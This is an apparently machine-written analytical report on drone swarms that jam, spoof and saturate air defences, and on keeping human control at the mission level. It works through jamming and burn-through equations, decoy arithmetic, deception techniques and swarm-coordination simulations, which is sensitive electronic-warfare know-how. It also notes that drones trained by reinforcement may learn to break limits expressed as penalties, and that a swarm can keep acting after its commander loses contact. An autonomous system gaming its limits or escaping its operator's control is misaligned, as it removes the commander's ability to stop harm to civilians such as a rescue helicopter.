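# Autonomous drone swarms for jamming, spoofing and disrupting air defences, and human control at the level of the mission

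## What a jamming swarm is and what its commander decides

A jamming swarm is a group of networked drones that use radio energy to keep an air defence from finding and tracking aircraft, and that divide the work among themselves without a person steering each one. Armed forces are interested because modern air defences keep expensive aircraft at a distance, and losing a cheap drone is more acceptable than losing a jet with a crew. In most proposals, people set the mission and its limits, and software on the drones decides the details in flight. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli (2020), in *Swarm Robotics*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, found no military swarm in operational use. Armed forces have run trials since then, and specialists still disagree about whether anything flying today counts as a swarm.

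### An imagined mission

Suppose a commander has to get four transport aircraft past a defended stretch of coast at night. She has thirty small drones. Some carry jammers, some carry transmitters that imitate the radar echo of a larger aircraft, and all carry receivers.

The objective of her order is to keep the radars in a certain area from guiding missiles at the transports. The drones must stay within a box on the map that has a floor, a ceiling and a border, and the mission runs from 02:00 to 02:40. Its limits are no explosives and no transmission on the frequencies of a nearby civil airport. Under its stop conditions, the drones turn back if fewer than twelve remain, if she recalls them, or if they have heard nothing from her for fifteen minutes.

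The drones launch and fly towards the box. The commander has fixed its edges, and the software picks each drone's path inside it. When the US Air Force tested Perdix, a swarm of 103 tiny drones, someone requested a flight plan for each drone. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli relate that planners had to change their thinking to "you need a box".

Near the coast, the drones' receivers pick up three radars. The drones compare bearings to estimate each radar's position. Before launch, specialists loaded a library of radar signals and marked the ones the swarm may jam, so the software matches incoming signals against that library. The commander's order should cover signals that match nothing in the library. Here the commander has decided that the drones should report them and leave them alone.

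The drones then divide the jobs among themselves, for example by auction. Each drone calculates how well its position, battery and payload suit it to a job, and the drone with the best bid takes the job. Some drones start jamming the nearest radar while others spread out and imitate incoming aircraft. The commander chose the mix of payloads and gave permission to jam and deceive, but she did not choose which drone does which job.

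Then one radar goes silent and another starts up behind a hill, so the drones run the auction again. The defenders shoot down four drones, including the one that was coordinating the rest. The remaining drones replace it according to a rule the designers wrote in advance. In two examples given by Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, the drone with the lowest tail number takes over, or the one flying highest does. Either rule works only if the successor has the equipment to coordinate the others.

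At 02:30 the commander's screen freezes because the defenders are jamming too. This begins a loss of link, a period in which the swarm cannot receive orders or report to her. At 02:32 a rescue helicopter takes off inside the area and needs a frequency that the drones are jamming. She wants to stop the jamming but cannot. At 02:40 the time limit in her order runs out, the drones stop transmitting, and the software picks their routes home.

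### Where the swarm acts on an air defence

Such a mission targets an integrated air defence, in which radars, command posts and launchers are linked so that one can act on what another detects. *Breaking Integrated Air Defence with Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Swarms* (Filbert, 2016) uses the term for a network of detection and tracking radars coupled with missiles, as distinct from a single missile system or warship. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2019) defines electronic attack as the use of electromagnetic energy to degrade or deny an enemy's use of the spectrum, and distinguishes it from electronic support, the listening that the drones did as they neared the coast.

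Jamming overwhelms a receiver with unwanted signal so that it cannot pick out the intended one. Spoofing sends a false signal that the receiver processes as genuine, such as an invented radar echo or a wrong satellite position. The terms overlap, and IEEE's *Electronic Warfare*, an engineering reference page, calls false signals "deception jamming". A decoy is a cheap vehicle or transmitter made to look like a real attacker. Saturation means presenting more targets than a defence can engage in the time it has.

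| Link in the chain | Its job | How a swarm can interfere |
|---|---|---|
| Search radar | Sweeps a wide area and shows that something is there | Jamming buries distant echoes in noise; decoys and invented echoes add aircraft that do not exist |
| Tracking radar | Follows a target closely enough to aim at it | Jamming breaks the track; spoofing shifts the target's apparent position or speed |
| Command post | Combines reports, ranks threats and assigns launchers | Decoys cost the crew time; jamming of radio links cuts the post off from its radars |
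| Launcher | Fires from a limited stock of missiles, then needs reloading | Saturation brings in more targets than it can engage; a missile spent on a decoy is gone |
| Interceptor | Flies to the target, guided from the ground or by its own seeker | Jamming blocks the guidance signal; a decoy draws the missile away |

Suppressing an air defence means keeping it from working for a time, which doesn't require destroying anything. Forty minutes would have been enough for the four transports. But suppression has limits. A radar echo grows stronger as the aircraft comes closer, until it stands out above the noise. The distance within which a radar can detect its target despite jamming is called the burn-through range, and simple equations govern it. If the parts of the defence are linked, a launcher may also still be able to fire using data from another radar when one is jammed. That is a large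 part of the case for using many scattered jammers instead of one powerful one.

The attacker relies on radio too. In 2022, the trade magazine European Security & Defence described the network between a swarm's drones as a significant vulnerability, because the drones have to exchange information continuously and a defender can detect and then jam their signals. The article presents listening for these signals as the first line of defence against a swarm.

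### Swarms, salvos and remotely flown drones

In a swarm, drones divide tasks and adjust to one another without a person directing each one. Thirty drones that are launched together and fly fixed routes without coordinating in flight are a salvo. If four of them are lost, the others do not take over their tasks. If each of the thirty has its own pilot, they are remotely flown drones under unit-level control, which means that a person steers or approves the actions of each vehicle. This requires many pilots and many working radio links.

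Ekelhof and Persi Paoli also emphasise coordination. Their working definition of a swarm is a multi-robot system whose robots "coordinate their actions to work collectively towards the execution of a goal". The number of robots matters less. Some of the experts they cite would accept two vehicles as a swarm, and others want at least forty. The light show at the 2018 Winter Olympics used 1,218 drones, nearly twelve times as many as Perdix, but it doesn't meet the definition because an external computer commanded every drone.

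Bates and Quick (2025), in *Drones Aren't Swarming Yet*, use a stricter definition. They require a shared picture of the situation and shared control across the whole group, so that no single loss breaks it. This excludes groups that follow a leader drone, and a hundred drones that one person operates. In August 2025 they wrote that they had seen no true swarm anywhere by that standard. Bates runs a start-up that licenses the sort of software she finds missing, so the claim deserves some caution, but the distinction between such groups and a true swarm is sound.

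Official usage is looser. When Dstl, Britain's defence science laboratory, described an army trial with eight drones in September 2026, it quoted a brigadier who defined true swarms as "groups of robots that are commanded as collaborative groups". The stricter test matters for whether a swarm survives against a defence, since a group with one irreplaceable leader can fail all at once. It matters less for the commander's role, because whether or not the group passes it, she gives orders to the group and leaves control of each drone to the software.

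### Approval, veto and mission-level control

A useful way to tell the forms of human control apart is to ask what happens when the person does nothing.

Under approval of each action, the software proposes an action and waits for a person's answer. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli describe a similar arrangement in CODE, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, in which the vehicles recommended actions and a supervisor could approve them, reject them or tell the group to collect more data. Under supervision with a veto, the action goes ahead unless the person stops it. European Security & Defence describes something close to this, with controllers who supervise the swarm and step in when they see a need or when the swarm sends a request. Under mission-level control, the person sets the objective, area, time, limits and stop conditions, and the vehicles choose their own actions within them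 without further instructions. The person may not be able to see what they do.

A person who approves each action is usually said to be "in the loop", and a person who can veto actions is "on the loop". Under mission-level control, the commander's place in this scheme depends on the communications link. She is on the loop while she can watch the drones and recall them, but out of the loop once the link fails, even if official documents describe her role differently.

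People nevertheless describe mission-level control as keeping a human "in the loop", partly because the loop can be short or long. In debates about autonomous weapons, it usually means the short cycle in which a machine detects a target, selects it and acts. In military command, it means the long cycle of deciding, giving orders, watching the result and deciding again, which includes the commander who wrote the order. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli favour this wider view, arguing that many people at several levels shape an attack before anyone fires, and that a debate about the final decision alone leaves them out. That seems right as a description of how armed forces work. With a jamming swarm, though, the watching may stop soon after launch, which leaves a gap in the long cycle between giving orders and deciding again. The phrase is also reassuring, and a speaker can use it to mean the long cycle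 when the audience takes it to mean the short one.

One mission can mix these forms. In *Commanding the Swarm*, Scharre (2015) imagines one person monitoring the health of the vehicles, another setting goals and a third approving high-risk actions such as the use of force. The commander on the coast could leave jamming to the drones but require her own approval for any explosive attack. No such attack could then happen while the link was down.

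Officers already command people in a way that resembles mission-level control. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli cite Indian doctrine, under which commanders should describe the "what" of a task without specifying the "way". But a lieutenant who receives such an order understands much that it leaves out. In 2020 Ekelhof and Persi Paoli thought it unreasonable to expect robots to carry out an order like "take that hill". They considered it feasible for robots to go to an area, search it or patrol its edge, provided that programmers had defined each term beforehand. CSIS's *Cockpit or Command Center?*, a think-tank study of drones that fly alongside crewed jets, argues that the US military still needs a clear concept of mission command for autonomous aircraft.

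The written limits therefore have to cover what people would otherwise leave to shared understanding. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, reports on a Swedish drone that chose its own target but relied on a map drawn by a human. Priorities can serve the same purpose. According to РБК-Украина's *Дроны НАТО обойдут РЭБ*, a Ukrainian news item that draws on Ars Technica, software in a Swedish test in January 2026 used priorities loaded in advance to pick an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable target, without a direct command. The test involved a single strike drone rather than a jamming swarm, but in both cases people make their decisions before the flight.

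### Where the idea came from

Swarming entered military theory as a way of organising soldiers. In *Swarming and the Future of Conflict*, a RAND Corporation study, Arquilla and Ronfeldt (2000) sorted the history of battle into melee, massing, manoeuvre and swarming. They defined swarming as repeated strikes from all directions by small, dispersed, networked units. Each unit would be roughly the size of a platoon and have "topsight", a view of much of the overall campaign. Drones appear in the study mainly as one of several existing tools.

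Everything in this scheme depends on communications. A melee needs the least information, while swarming depends completely on fast and robust links, which is a problem in a battle where both sides are jamming. Swarming had mixed results in the historical cases that Arquilla and Ronfeldt assembled. British fighters swarmed successfully in the Battle of Britain, while German submarines hunted in packs and lost the Battle of the Atlantic. Information operations were crucial to both outcomes.

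Scharre (2014), in *Robotics on the Battlefield Part II: The Coming Swarm*, applied the idea to robots and argued that cooperating autonomous machines could bring greater mass, intelligence, coordination and speed. His 2015 essay expected human command "at the mission level" and suggested that drones could coordinate by observing one another, as birds in a flock do, which would leave no direct communications to jam. The drawback, he acknowledged, is that people cannot necessarily predict the drones' specific actions.

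The Joint Air Power Competence Centre, a military think tank in Germany, then published Filbert's article on using swarms for electronic attack on air defences. It describes a one-year US project, begun in July 2015, to write a concept for using such swarms and refine it over three rounds of simulation, with data equivalent to hundreds of swarm flights. Filbert argued that US forces relied too heavily on long-range weapons and advanced aircraft, and that swarms could complement both. The article gives no results.

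Progress since then has been slower than some politicians promised. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli record that in February 2019 the British defence secretary said the country would field swarming drones by the end of that year to confuse and overwhelm air defences. In September 2026 Dstl reported experiments with eight drones and named their tasks as intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance.

Two questions remain to be settled with evidence. The first is whether a swarm of thirty cheap drones could keep a modern integrated air defence from firing for forty minutes, against crews who notice what is happening and adapt. The second is whether mission-level control keeps people in charge, so that the drones do what the commander meant and she can stop them when the facts change.

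Ekelhof and Persi Paoli compared ways of organising a swarm and found that putting one drone in control makes the swarm more predictable but more fragile. Broadcasting a goal to all the drones and letting each work out its part lets the swarm survive losses but makes it harder to predict. For a saturation attack on air defences, they suggest that resilience and speed may be the most important attributes. The commander is also likely to lose contact with the swarm during such an attack.

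## What physics and arithmetic say about overwhelming a defence

A radar's signal has to reach the aircraft and come back, while a jammer's signal travels one way. This difference explains how a small drone can interfere with a large radar, but it also limits what extra drones can add. Saturation needs a separate calculation of how many shots a defence can fire before the attackers arrive. Both calculations are simple, but they rest on assumptions that a competent defender will try to break.

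### Why a weak jammer can hide a large aircraft

Radio energy spreads as it travels. At twice the distance it covers four times the area, so an antenna collects a quarter as much of it. A radar pulse weakens this way on the way out, and its echo does the same on the way back, so doubling the distance to an aircraft cuts the echo to one sixteenth. MSOE's *RADAR Equation*, a set of lecture slides from an American engineering school, states that doubling a radar's search range takes 16 times the average power. A jammer's signal travels only one way, so doubling the jammer's distance cuts its signal to a quarter.

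In symbols, a radar with power Pt and antenna gain Gt delivers Pt × Gt / (4π × Rt²) watts to each square metre at the target. The target reflects what falls on an area σ. The reflection then spreads out over the same distance, which divides it by 4π × Rt² again. The jammer's signal reaches the radar with a strength of Pj × Gj / (4π × Rj²). Dividing the jammer's signal by the echo gives the jamming-to-signal ratio:

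J/S = (4π × Pj × Gj × Rt⁴) / (Pt × Gt × σ × Rj²)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| J, S | Jamming power and echo power that the radar receives |
| Pj, Pt | Transmitter power of the jammer and of the radar, in watts |
| Gj, Gt | Antenna gain of the jammer and of the radar: how much more strongly the antenna sends in its best direction than an antenna that sends equally in all directions |
| σ | Radar cross-section: how large the target appears to the radar, in square metres |
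| Rt | Distance from the radar to the target, in metres |
| Rj | Distance from the radar to the jammer, in metres |

This version assumes that the jamming enters through the same antenna beam as the echo, and that all its power falls on frequencies the radar is using. RF Cafe's *Support Jamming*, a web copy of a chapter from an electronic warfare handbook, adds a correction for each, and both corrections matter a lot for drones.

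If the target carries its own jammer, both are the same distance from the radar, and the jamming-to-signal ratio grows with the square of that distance. The US Air Force Academy's teaching tool *Jammer / J/S Explorer* plots this curve. A separate jammer can be much closer to the radar than the aircraft it protects. With equal antennas and the same bearing, the jamming depends only on Pj / Rj², the jammer's power divided by the square of its distance from the radar, so 1 watt at 10 km produces as much jamming as 100 watts at 100 km. A drone that gets close can therefore jam the radar as strongly as a much more powerful jammer that stays out of missile range.

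### Why closeness matters more than numbers

Jamming hides an aircraft only while J/S stays above some threshold. USAFA's *Electromagnetic Attack*, a course reading, puts the threshold for a modern radar at roughly 10, so the radar can still follow a target when the jamming is ten times as strong as the echo. The burn-through range is the distance at which the ratio falls to that threshold as the aircraft approaches. For N identical jammers at the same distance and a threshold K, the equation gives:

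Burn-through range = [(K × Pt × Gt × σ × Rj²) / (4π × N × Pj × Gj)]^(1/4)

Adding drones shortens the burn-through range slowly because their number enters the formula under a fourth root. Doubling the drones cuts the range by about 16%, and halving the range takes 16 times as many drones. The jammers' distance has a larger effect because it is squared inside the root. Halving that distance cuts the burn-through range by about 29%, and quartering it cuts the range in half.

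Suppose the commander's thirty drones hold a radar's burn-through range at 40 km, and the route of her four transports passes 20 km from the radar. To halve the burn-through range, she could send 480 drones, or send the same thirty to a quarter of their distance from the radar. The range also varies with the fourth root of the target's radar cross-section, so aircraft with a tenth of the echo would reduce it to about 22 km, but she can do little to shrink the echo of a large transport.

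Bearing can matter even more than distance. A radar antenna is most sensitive in one narrow direction, the main beam, but it also picks up weak signals from other directions through its side lobes. According to RF Cafe, the side lobes are usually more than a thousand times less sensitive than the main beam. One drone in the main beam therefore produces more than thirty times as much jamming as thirty equally distant drones in the side lobes. When the radar points at a transport, the most useful drones are close to the line between the two.

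Thirty drones spread evenly over a 60-degree arc put one drone in every two degrees, so a beam two degrees wide would nearly always have one in it. The extra drones cover more directions but add little strength in any single direction.

| Change from a burn-through range of 40 km | New burn-through range |
|---|---|
| Twice as many drones | 34 km |
| Sixteen times as many drones | 20 km |
| Same drones at half the distance | 28 km |
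| Same drones at a quarter of the distance | 20 km |
| Same drones, but their jamming enters through side lobes a thousand times less sensitive | 225 km, or the radar's normal range if that is shorter |

*Airborne Electromagnetic Warfare in NATO* (Bronk, 2025), a paper for the British think tank RUSI, reaches a similar conclusion from interviews with specialists. Modern radars change frequency quickly and reject interference from the side, so a jamming aircraft at a safe distance needs much more power than it used to. Jammers that fly inside the defended area are more likely to stay in line with the radar's main beam. Bronk expects this advantage to grow as radars get better at rejecting interference from the side.

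The same rule works against the swarm's radio link. If the commander's transmitter is 100 km from a drone and a defender's jammer is 10 km away, the jammer can match the commander's signal with one hundredth of the power. Directional antennas and frequency hopping reduce this handicap but don't eliminate it. The best positions for jamming a radar are therefore among the worst for receiving orders, which is a strong reason to give the drones their instructions before they leave.

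### Counting shots

Saturation depends more on time and stock than on radio power. Suppose a defence has six engagement channels, so it can engage six targets at once. Each engagement takes 20 seconds and the attackers are within reach for 120 seconds, so each channel can fire six times. That gives the defence 36 shots, of which 80% succeed. It fires once at each target and can't tell a decoy from an armed drone.

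If 24 armed drones come alone, the defence fires at all of them. On average it destroys 19.2 and 4.8 get through. If the same 24 are hidden among 48 decoys, the defence has 36 shots for 72 targets, so it fires at only half of the armed drones on average. It destroys 9.6 of them and 14.4 get through, three times as many as without decoys.

For A armed drones, D decoys, M shots and a success rate of p, the average number of armed drones that get through is A × (1 − p × M / (A + D)), as long as the targets outnumber the shots. The first twelve decoys in the example achieve nothing, because the defence had twelve spare shots. After that, each extra decoy adds less than the one before, and using 120 decoys instead of 48 would raise the average only from 14.4 to 19.2. Adding 48 armed drones instead of 48 decoys would raise it to 43.2, so the case for decoys depends on their being much cheaper than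 armed drones.

An average can also make a defence look safer than it is. Wilkening (2000), in *A simple model for calculating ballistic missile defense effectiveness*, defines the aim of a defence as a chosen probability that nothing gets through. By that standard the defence performs poorly even without decoys, because the chance that 24 single shots all succeed is 0.8 to the power of 24, or about half of one per cent.

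A real defence would fire its twelve remaining missiles at the drones that survived the first shots. Wilkening's model includes a mode in which the defence shoots, checks the result and shoots again. Against 24 armed drones alone, a second shot at each survivor cuts the average number getting through from 4.8 to about 1. If the crew can't see the results and has to choose in advance which twelve drones to shoot at twice, about 2.9 get through. Against 72 targets, second shots bring no gain because each uses a missile that could have been fired at another target.

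Recognising some of the decoys helps the defence more. Weiner and Rocklin, in *Discrimination Performance Requirements for Ballistic Missile Defense*, divide the mistakes into leakage, where the defence doesn't shoot at a real weapon, and false alarms, where it shoots at a decoy. Suppose the defence correctly dismisses three quarters of the 48 decoys but also dismisses a tenth of the armed drones. It then fires at 12 decoys and 21.6 armed drones, which is within its 36 shots. About 6.7 armed drones get through, less than half the earlier figure, including 2.4 that the defence never fired at. A decoy therefore has to look convincing to every sensor the defence uses, which makes it more expensive.

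Guns and cheap interceptors give the defence more shots. If cheap interceptors doubled the total to 72 at the same success rate, the average number getting through would fall from 14.4 back to 4.8, cancelling the effect of the 48 decoys. If guns instead destroyed half of whatever got past the missiles, the average would fall to 7.2, although a large enough group can saturate guns too. The model assumes that each shot can hit only one target, so it doesn't cover microwave weapons, which can hit several drones at once.

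The commander's drones carry no explosives, so she uses the same arithmetic to estimate how many transports survive. If the defence can't tell her 30 drones from her 4 transports, it has 36 shots for 34 targets. It fires at every transport and on average destroys 3.2 of the 4. Thirty drones would be too few to protect the transports by saturation alone.

Jamming could change that. If it lengthened each engagement from 20 seconds to 40, the defence would get 18 shots and the average loss would be 1.7 transports. If it also cut the success rate from 80% to 40%, the average loss would be about 0.8. The two effects multiply, which is the best argument for combining jamming with decoys. However, the doubled time and halved success rate are assumptions, and neither equation shows whether thirty small jammers could achieve them.

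### False echoes and false positions

A radar works out distance from the time an echo takes to return. USAFA's *Active Deception* describes a jammer that digitally records the radar's pulse and sends back a copy. If the copy arrives one microsecond late, the radar places the target 150 metres too far away, because light travels 300 metres in that time and the radar halves the figure to account for the round trip. Several copies with different delays produce several false targets, and a small shift in frequency gives each one a false speed.

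A search radar's crew then has to work out which contacts are real, and that takes time. Against a tracking radar, the jammer can place a stronger copy on top of the real echo and gradually increase the delay. If the tracking software follows the stronger signal, its estimate of the target's position drifts away from the aircraft. The jammer then stops transmitting, and the radar has to search again. According to USAFA, deception causes delay and uncertainty but rarely breaks a track permanently.

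False echoes cost less than physical decoys but are easier to detect. Pulses from one drone arrive from that drone's direction, whatever distance they imitate. A delayed copy arrives after the real echo, so a radar that follows the front edge of the return can keep tracking the aircraft. If the radar changes its pulse each time, a copy of the last pulse won't match the new one. Physical decoys avoid these problems because they are real flying objects. Russian forces send them among armed drones over Ukraine.

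Spoofing satellite navigation also works through timing. A receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of signals from several satellites. A spoofer sends imitations with slightly wrong timing, and a receiver that accepts them calculates the wrong position or time. The satellites are about 20,000 km up, so their signals are very weak when they arrive. A transmitter 20 km away is a thousand times closer and, with equal antennas, needs only a millionth of the power to match them.

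False satellite navigation signals may do little damage to an air defence. The crew of a fixed radar can enter its position by hand. Mobile launchers and equipment that takes its time from satellites are more vulnerable, though encrypted signals, independent clocks and motion sensors reduce the risk. The swarm may be more vulnerable than the air defence. Its geographical limit depends on each drone's navigation, so a drone that accepts a false position can leave the area the commander set while its software reports that it is inside.

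### How a defender replies

Changing frequency is a radar's most direct way to counter jamming. USAFA's *Electromagnetic Protect* describes a radar that hops between 20 channels. A jammer that covers four of them lets 80% of the pulses through. If it covers all 20, it has only a twentieth of its power on each, and by the fourth-root rule the burn-through range roughly doubles. Wide coverage can waste even more power, as in RF Cafe's example of a 500-watt jammer that spreads its noise over 200 megahertz. A radar with a 3-megahertz bandwidth receives only the equivalent of a 7.5-watt jammer.

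A swarm can assign different channels to different drones. *A Dynamic UAVs Cooperative Suppressive Jamming Method with Joint Task Assignment* (2025) proposes a method for dividing both targets and bandwidth among them. The swarm's total power is still limited, however the drones divide it.

Designers can also make the side lobes less sensitive, which weakens all jamming from the side. A sidelobe canceller uses an extra antenna to measure the interference and subtracts it from the main signal. Each extra antenna can handle only a limited number of directions, so jammers on many bearings can exceed the cancellers' capacity. Jamming in the main beam is harder to remove because subtracting everything from that direction would also remove the aircraft's echo.

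Jamming also reveals the jammer. Its signal travels only one way to reach the defenders, and some missiles can home on it. Two listening stations can also fix the jammer's position by each measuring its bearing, without transmitting anything. Until the early 1980s Britain had a network that located jamming aircraft this way, about as accurately as radar would have.

A swarm makes it harder to locate drones by crossing the bearings of their signals from two stations. If each station measures 30 bearings, the lines can cross in as many as 900 places, of which only 30 are real drones. A third station, or a comparison of the signals' arrival times, removes most of the false crossings. The defender then has to decide whether each real drone is worth a missile.

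Defenders can keep their radars off for as long as possible and rely on cameras, heat sensors and receivers. USAFA notes that a switched-off radar is safe but useless. If these other sensors can't guide a missile and the crews keep their radars off for the full forty minutes, the commander has suppressed the defence without jamming anything. If the crews wait to switch them on until the transports are close, the drones have seconds to identify the radar and respond.

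The strongest defence is probably to compare the returns from several radars. A drone on the line between one radar and a transport is usually off the line from another, so its jamming enters the second radar through the side lobes. If the thirty drones divide equally among three similar radars, each radar receives a third of the jamming power and its burn-through range grows by about 32%. Comparing returns also exposes false echoes, because a target that exists only as a delayed pulse won't appear in the same place on both radars. The attacker has to jam or deceive all the radars at once and keep the false pictures consistent. Drones could help with that by cooperating, but they would need precise timing and working links between them.

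### What the equations leave out

The jamming equation includes the drone's transmitting power but not the battery that supplies it. A small drone with a 500 watt-hour battery that needs 250 watts to fly could stay up for two hours. If it carried a jammer that transmits 50 watts and turns a quarter of the electricity it draws into radio energy, the jammer would draw 200 watts, and 40 minutes of jamming would use as much energy as 32 minutes of flight.

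That leaves 88 minutes in the air, 40 of them in the box. At 100 km/h, the drone could travel about 40 km each way with no reserve. Someone would have to launch it from a ship, an aircraft or ground within 40 km of the box, and a defended coast makes that difficult. A bigger drone could carry more energy, but it would cost more and be easier to hit.

Size also limits the antenna. A small antenna concentrates less of its power in one direction than a large one does, so the drone's gain in the equation is low. Bronk points out that limits on antenna size, power and cooling already leave most fighter jets with weak jammers compared with large ground radars. Cheap, long-endurance drones also tend to be slow and propeller-driven, and they would need new launch and support arrangements to operate alongside fast jets. In March 2025, Bronk described the development of drone-mounted jammers as largely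 experimental.

The equation also assumes a clear line of sight between jammer and radar. The Earth's curvature blocks that line beyond about 54 km for a drone at 100 metres and a radar antenna at 10 metres, and hills can shorten the distance. Flying higher restores the line of sight but exposes the drone for longer. A drone that comes within 10 km to jam more effectively may also be within range of guns, and the equation does not account for the risk of being shot down.

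Finally, the calculation assumes that the drones recognise the radar. Bronk reports that crews can reprogram many Russian and Chinese radars through a USB connection to change the signals they send. In early 2022, American F-35s patrolling NATO's eastern border didn't always identify Russian air defence radars operating in modes NATO had not recorded. The pilots knew from other intelligence what the radars were, but the commander's drones have only their signal library and leave unknown signals alone. A radar in an unfamiliar mode would therefore keep working, even with a powerful enough jammer directly in its beam.

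## What simulations and war games find

The burn-through formula adds up the drones' power as if each one were always jamming the right radar on the right frequency. In flight, software has to assign the drones to radars and frequencies, and reassign them whenever a radar changes its behaviour or the defenders shoot down a drone. Engineers study this problem in simulations, where equations also represent the radars. War games add people who plan and respond to each other, usually with hypothetical drones.

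### Dividing the work

Suppose the commander's thirty drones face three similar radars that all hop across the same range of frequencies. A simple plan assigns ten drones to each radar and a tenth of the frequencies to each drone. The defenders then shoot down four drones from the same group of ten. If all the drones are equally well placed, the effect of the loss depends on how the other 26 respond.

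| Response of the surviving drones | Effect at the radar that lost four jammers |
|---|---|
| They carry on as before | 40% of its pulses escape the jamming |
| The six left in the group each cover more frequencies | No gap, but the burn-through range grows by 14% |
| All 26 divide the work again, into groups of nine, nine and eight | No gap, and the burn-through range grows by 6% |

In the last case, the other two radars face nine drones instead of ten, which lengthens their burn-through ranges by about 3%. The swarm's jamming is almost as effective as before, although it has lost 13% of its jammers.

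In practice, some drones are better placed than others. One drone may be the best placed to jam each of two radars, but it can't jam both at full power at once. The number of possible plans also grows very quickly with the number of drones. If twelve drones can each jam one of three radars or stay silent, there are almost 17 million ways to assign them, even before considering frequencies. For thirty drones there are more than a billion billion. No computer on a small drone can check them all every few seconds, so designers need a shortcut.

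### Optimisation and learning

One approach is optimisation. Designers write a formula that scores any plan and a set of rules that every plan must obey, such as one radar per drone or a ban on the airport's frequencies. Software then searches for a plan with a high score. People can read the formula and change it, for instance by giving more weight to the radar closest to the transports. However, the search needs up-to-date information about all the drones and radars, and it has to run again when the situation changes.

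The other approach, multi-agent reinforcement learning, does most of its computation before the flight. A simulator runs the mission many thousands of times while each drone's software tries different actions and receives a reward when the group does well. During training, a separate program with access to the whole simulated battle can judge how much each drone contributed. That program is not used during the flight, when each drone acts on its own sensor data and any messages it receives. Researchers call this centralised training with decentralised execution.

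A trained drone can decide quickly and can keep acting when it is cut off from the others. But it has learned to beat the radars in the simulator, and it may perform poorly against a defender who behaves differently. It is also harder to redirect, because a commander's new priority will only have the intended effect if the training covered priorities of that kind. Designers often express limits as penalties in the reward, and a drone may learn to break a limit when doing so gains more reward than the penalty removes. A firm limit therefore needs a separate check that blocks any forbidden action the trained software selects.

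### Twelve drones against three radars

In *A Dynamic UAVs Cooperative Suppressive Jamming Method with Joint Task Assignment*, Ruiqing Han and colleagues used optimisation to hide an aircraft from three radars whose frequencies hop at random across 500 megahertz. Each of the twelve simulated drones transmits one watt, while each radar transmits ten kilowatts. Every five seconds, the software assigns each drone to a radar or keeps it silent, then divides the frequencies among the drones assigned to the same radar.

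The score for each radar combines how much of its frequency range the drones cover with how strongly they jam each part. The software averages the three radars' scores, weighting each by the threat that radar poses. With equal weights, the method scored 0.948 out of a possible 1 at the first step and 0.907 at the tenth, as the aircraft came closer and its echo grew stronger.

The method beat three simpler schemes under every set of weights the researchers tested. The paper plots the margins as curves but doesn't give numbers. Two of the schemes were weak because they sent six drones against each of the first two radars and none against the third. The other scheme was a fairer comparison because it chose radars in the same way as the full method, but it split the frequencies equally.

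The software's saving in computing may matter more for small drones. It uses a statistical model to predict how good an assignment will be without first working out the best division of frequencies. When the researchers removed that model and kept the same computing budget, the search found no workable plan. The software also stores good plans from earlier steps, so later updates needed only 30% as many rounds of searching as the first plan.

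Han and colleagues included a penalty for each drone that transmits, to represent the risk of detection and the burden of communication. When they raised the penalty, more drones stayed silent. The commander should choose the penalty and the weight of each radar before the mission, even though they look like technical settings. If she cares far more about one radar than the others, the software can only account for that through the radar's weight.

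With an average score, a serious failure can go unnoticed. If two radars are perfectly jammed and the third scores 0.85, the average is 0.95, and the two schemes that left the third radar unjammed could still have scored as much as 0.67. In an integrated air defence, the least-jammed radar may matter more than the average, because it can pass its data to the launchers. A score based on that radar would be more useful to the commander.

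According to the coordinates in the paper, the aircraft also starts about 80 km from the nearest radar and is still more than 60 km away at the end. The commander's transports pass within 20 km, where the echo would be more than a hundred times as strong as at 65 km. A high score in this simulation is therefore weak evidence that her drones could protect the transports.

Han and colleagues did test the effect of errors in the software's estimates of the radars' frequency range. Typical errors of 10% lowered the score by 23% to 25%, and typical errors of 50% lowered it by 30% to 31%. An estimate that is too low leaves some frequencies unjammed, while one that is too high wastes power outside the radar's range. The drop at 10% is surprisingly steep, since an estimate 10% too low leaves only a tenth of the range unjammed. Part of that drop may come from the way the paper scores gaps in coverage.

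In the simulation, the drones have the radars' locations and hold fixed positions suited to them. For each radar, the software favours the drone in its main beam. If that drone is 7 km from the radar, and the radar is actually 1 km to one side of where the planners thought, the drone is about eight degrees off the line to the aircraft. With a beam two degrees wide, its jamming would enter through the side lobes and lose almost all its strength. A drone flying at 100 km/h would need 36 seconds to move back into line, if it had the radar's correct location.

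The simulated defenders never shoot down a drone, break a radio link or switch off a radar in response to the jamming, and the scores would no longer apply if they did. Dividing the work according to each drone's position should still help as long as the drones can find the radars and exchange messages, because the advantage comes from the geometry.

In *A Collaborative Jamming Algorithm Based on Multi-UAV Scheduling* (2023), Jiang, Zhou and colleagues studied a smaller problem in which up to four drones jam three radio receivers at known locations. Their software generally moved the drones as close to the receivers as the rules allowed while keeping the receivers inside the antenna beams. A drone working alone stayed farther back so that its beam covered more of the receivers. Adding drones improved the jamming under every scheme the researchers compared.

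Both studies therefore favour drones that are close and well aligned, but their agreement is weak evidence. Both simulations are built on the same basic relation between power, distance and antenna direction, so neither could have contradicted it. Their contribution is a way for software to find a good arrangement when there are too many to check.

### The radio links between the drones

A swarm can reassign tasks among its drones only if their messages get through. Suppose the commander's thirty drones spread out evenly along a 60-degree arc, 10 km from a radar. Neighbouring drones are then about 360 metres apart. A jammer next to the radar is about 28 times as far from each drone as the neighbouring drone is. With equal antennas, the jammer therefore needs about 770 times the neighbour's transmitting power to match the strength of the neighbour's signal.

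The commander's signal, which comes from 100 km away, is far easier to jam than the links between neighbouring drones. Even if her transmitter were a hundred times as powerful as a drone's radio, those links would be 770 times harder to jam than hers. The defenders could therefore cut her off while the drones continue to coordinate. This helps the swarm stay effective, but it may also leave the swarm carrying out an order that she can no longer change.

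Defenders can reduce this advantage. With a directional antenna that concentrates the jamming a hundredfold, they would need only about eight times the transmitting power of a neighbouring drone. Shooting down drones also helps, because doubling the gap between drones cuts the jamming power needed to a quarter. The drones can also interfere with their own messages, since they carry jammers and fly close together. They need to keep some frequencies clear, and a defender who discovers those frequencies knows which ones to jam.

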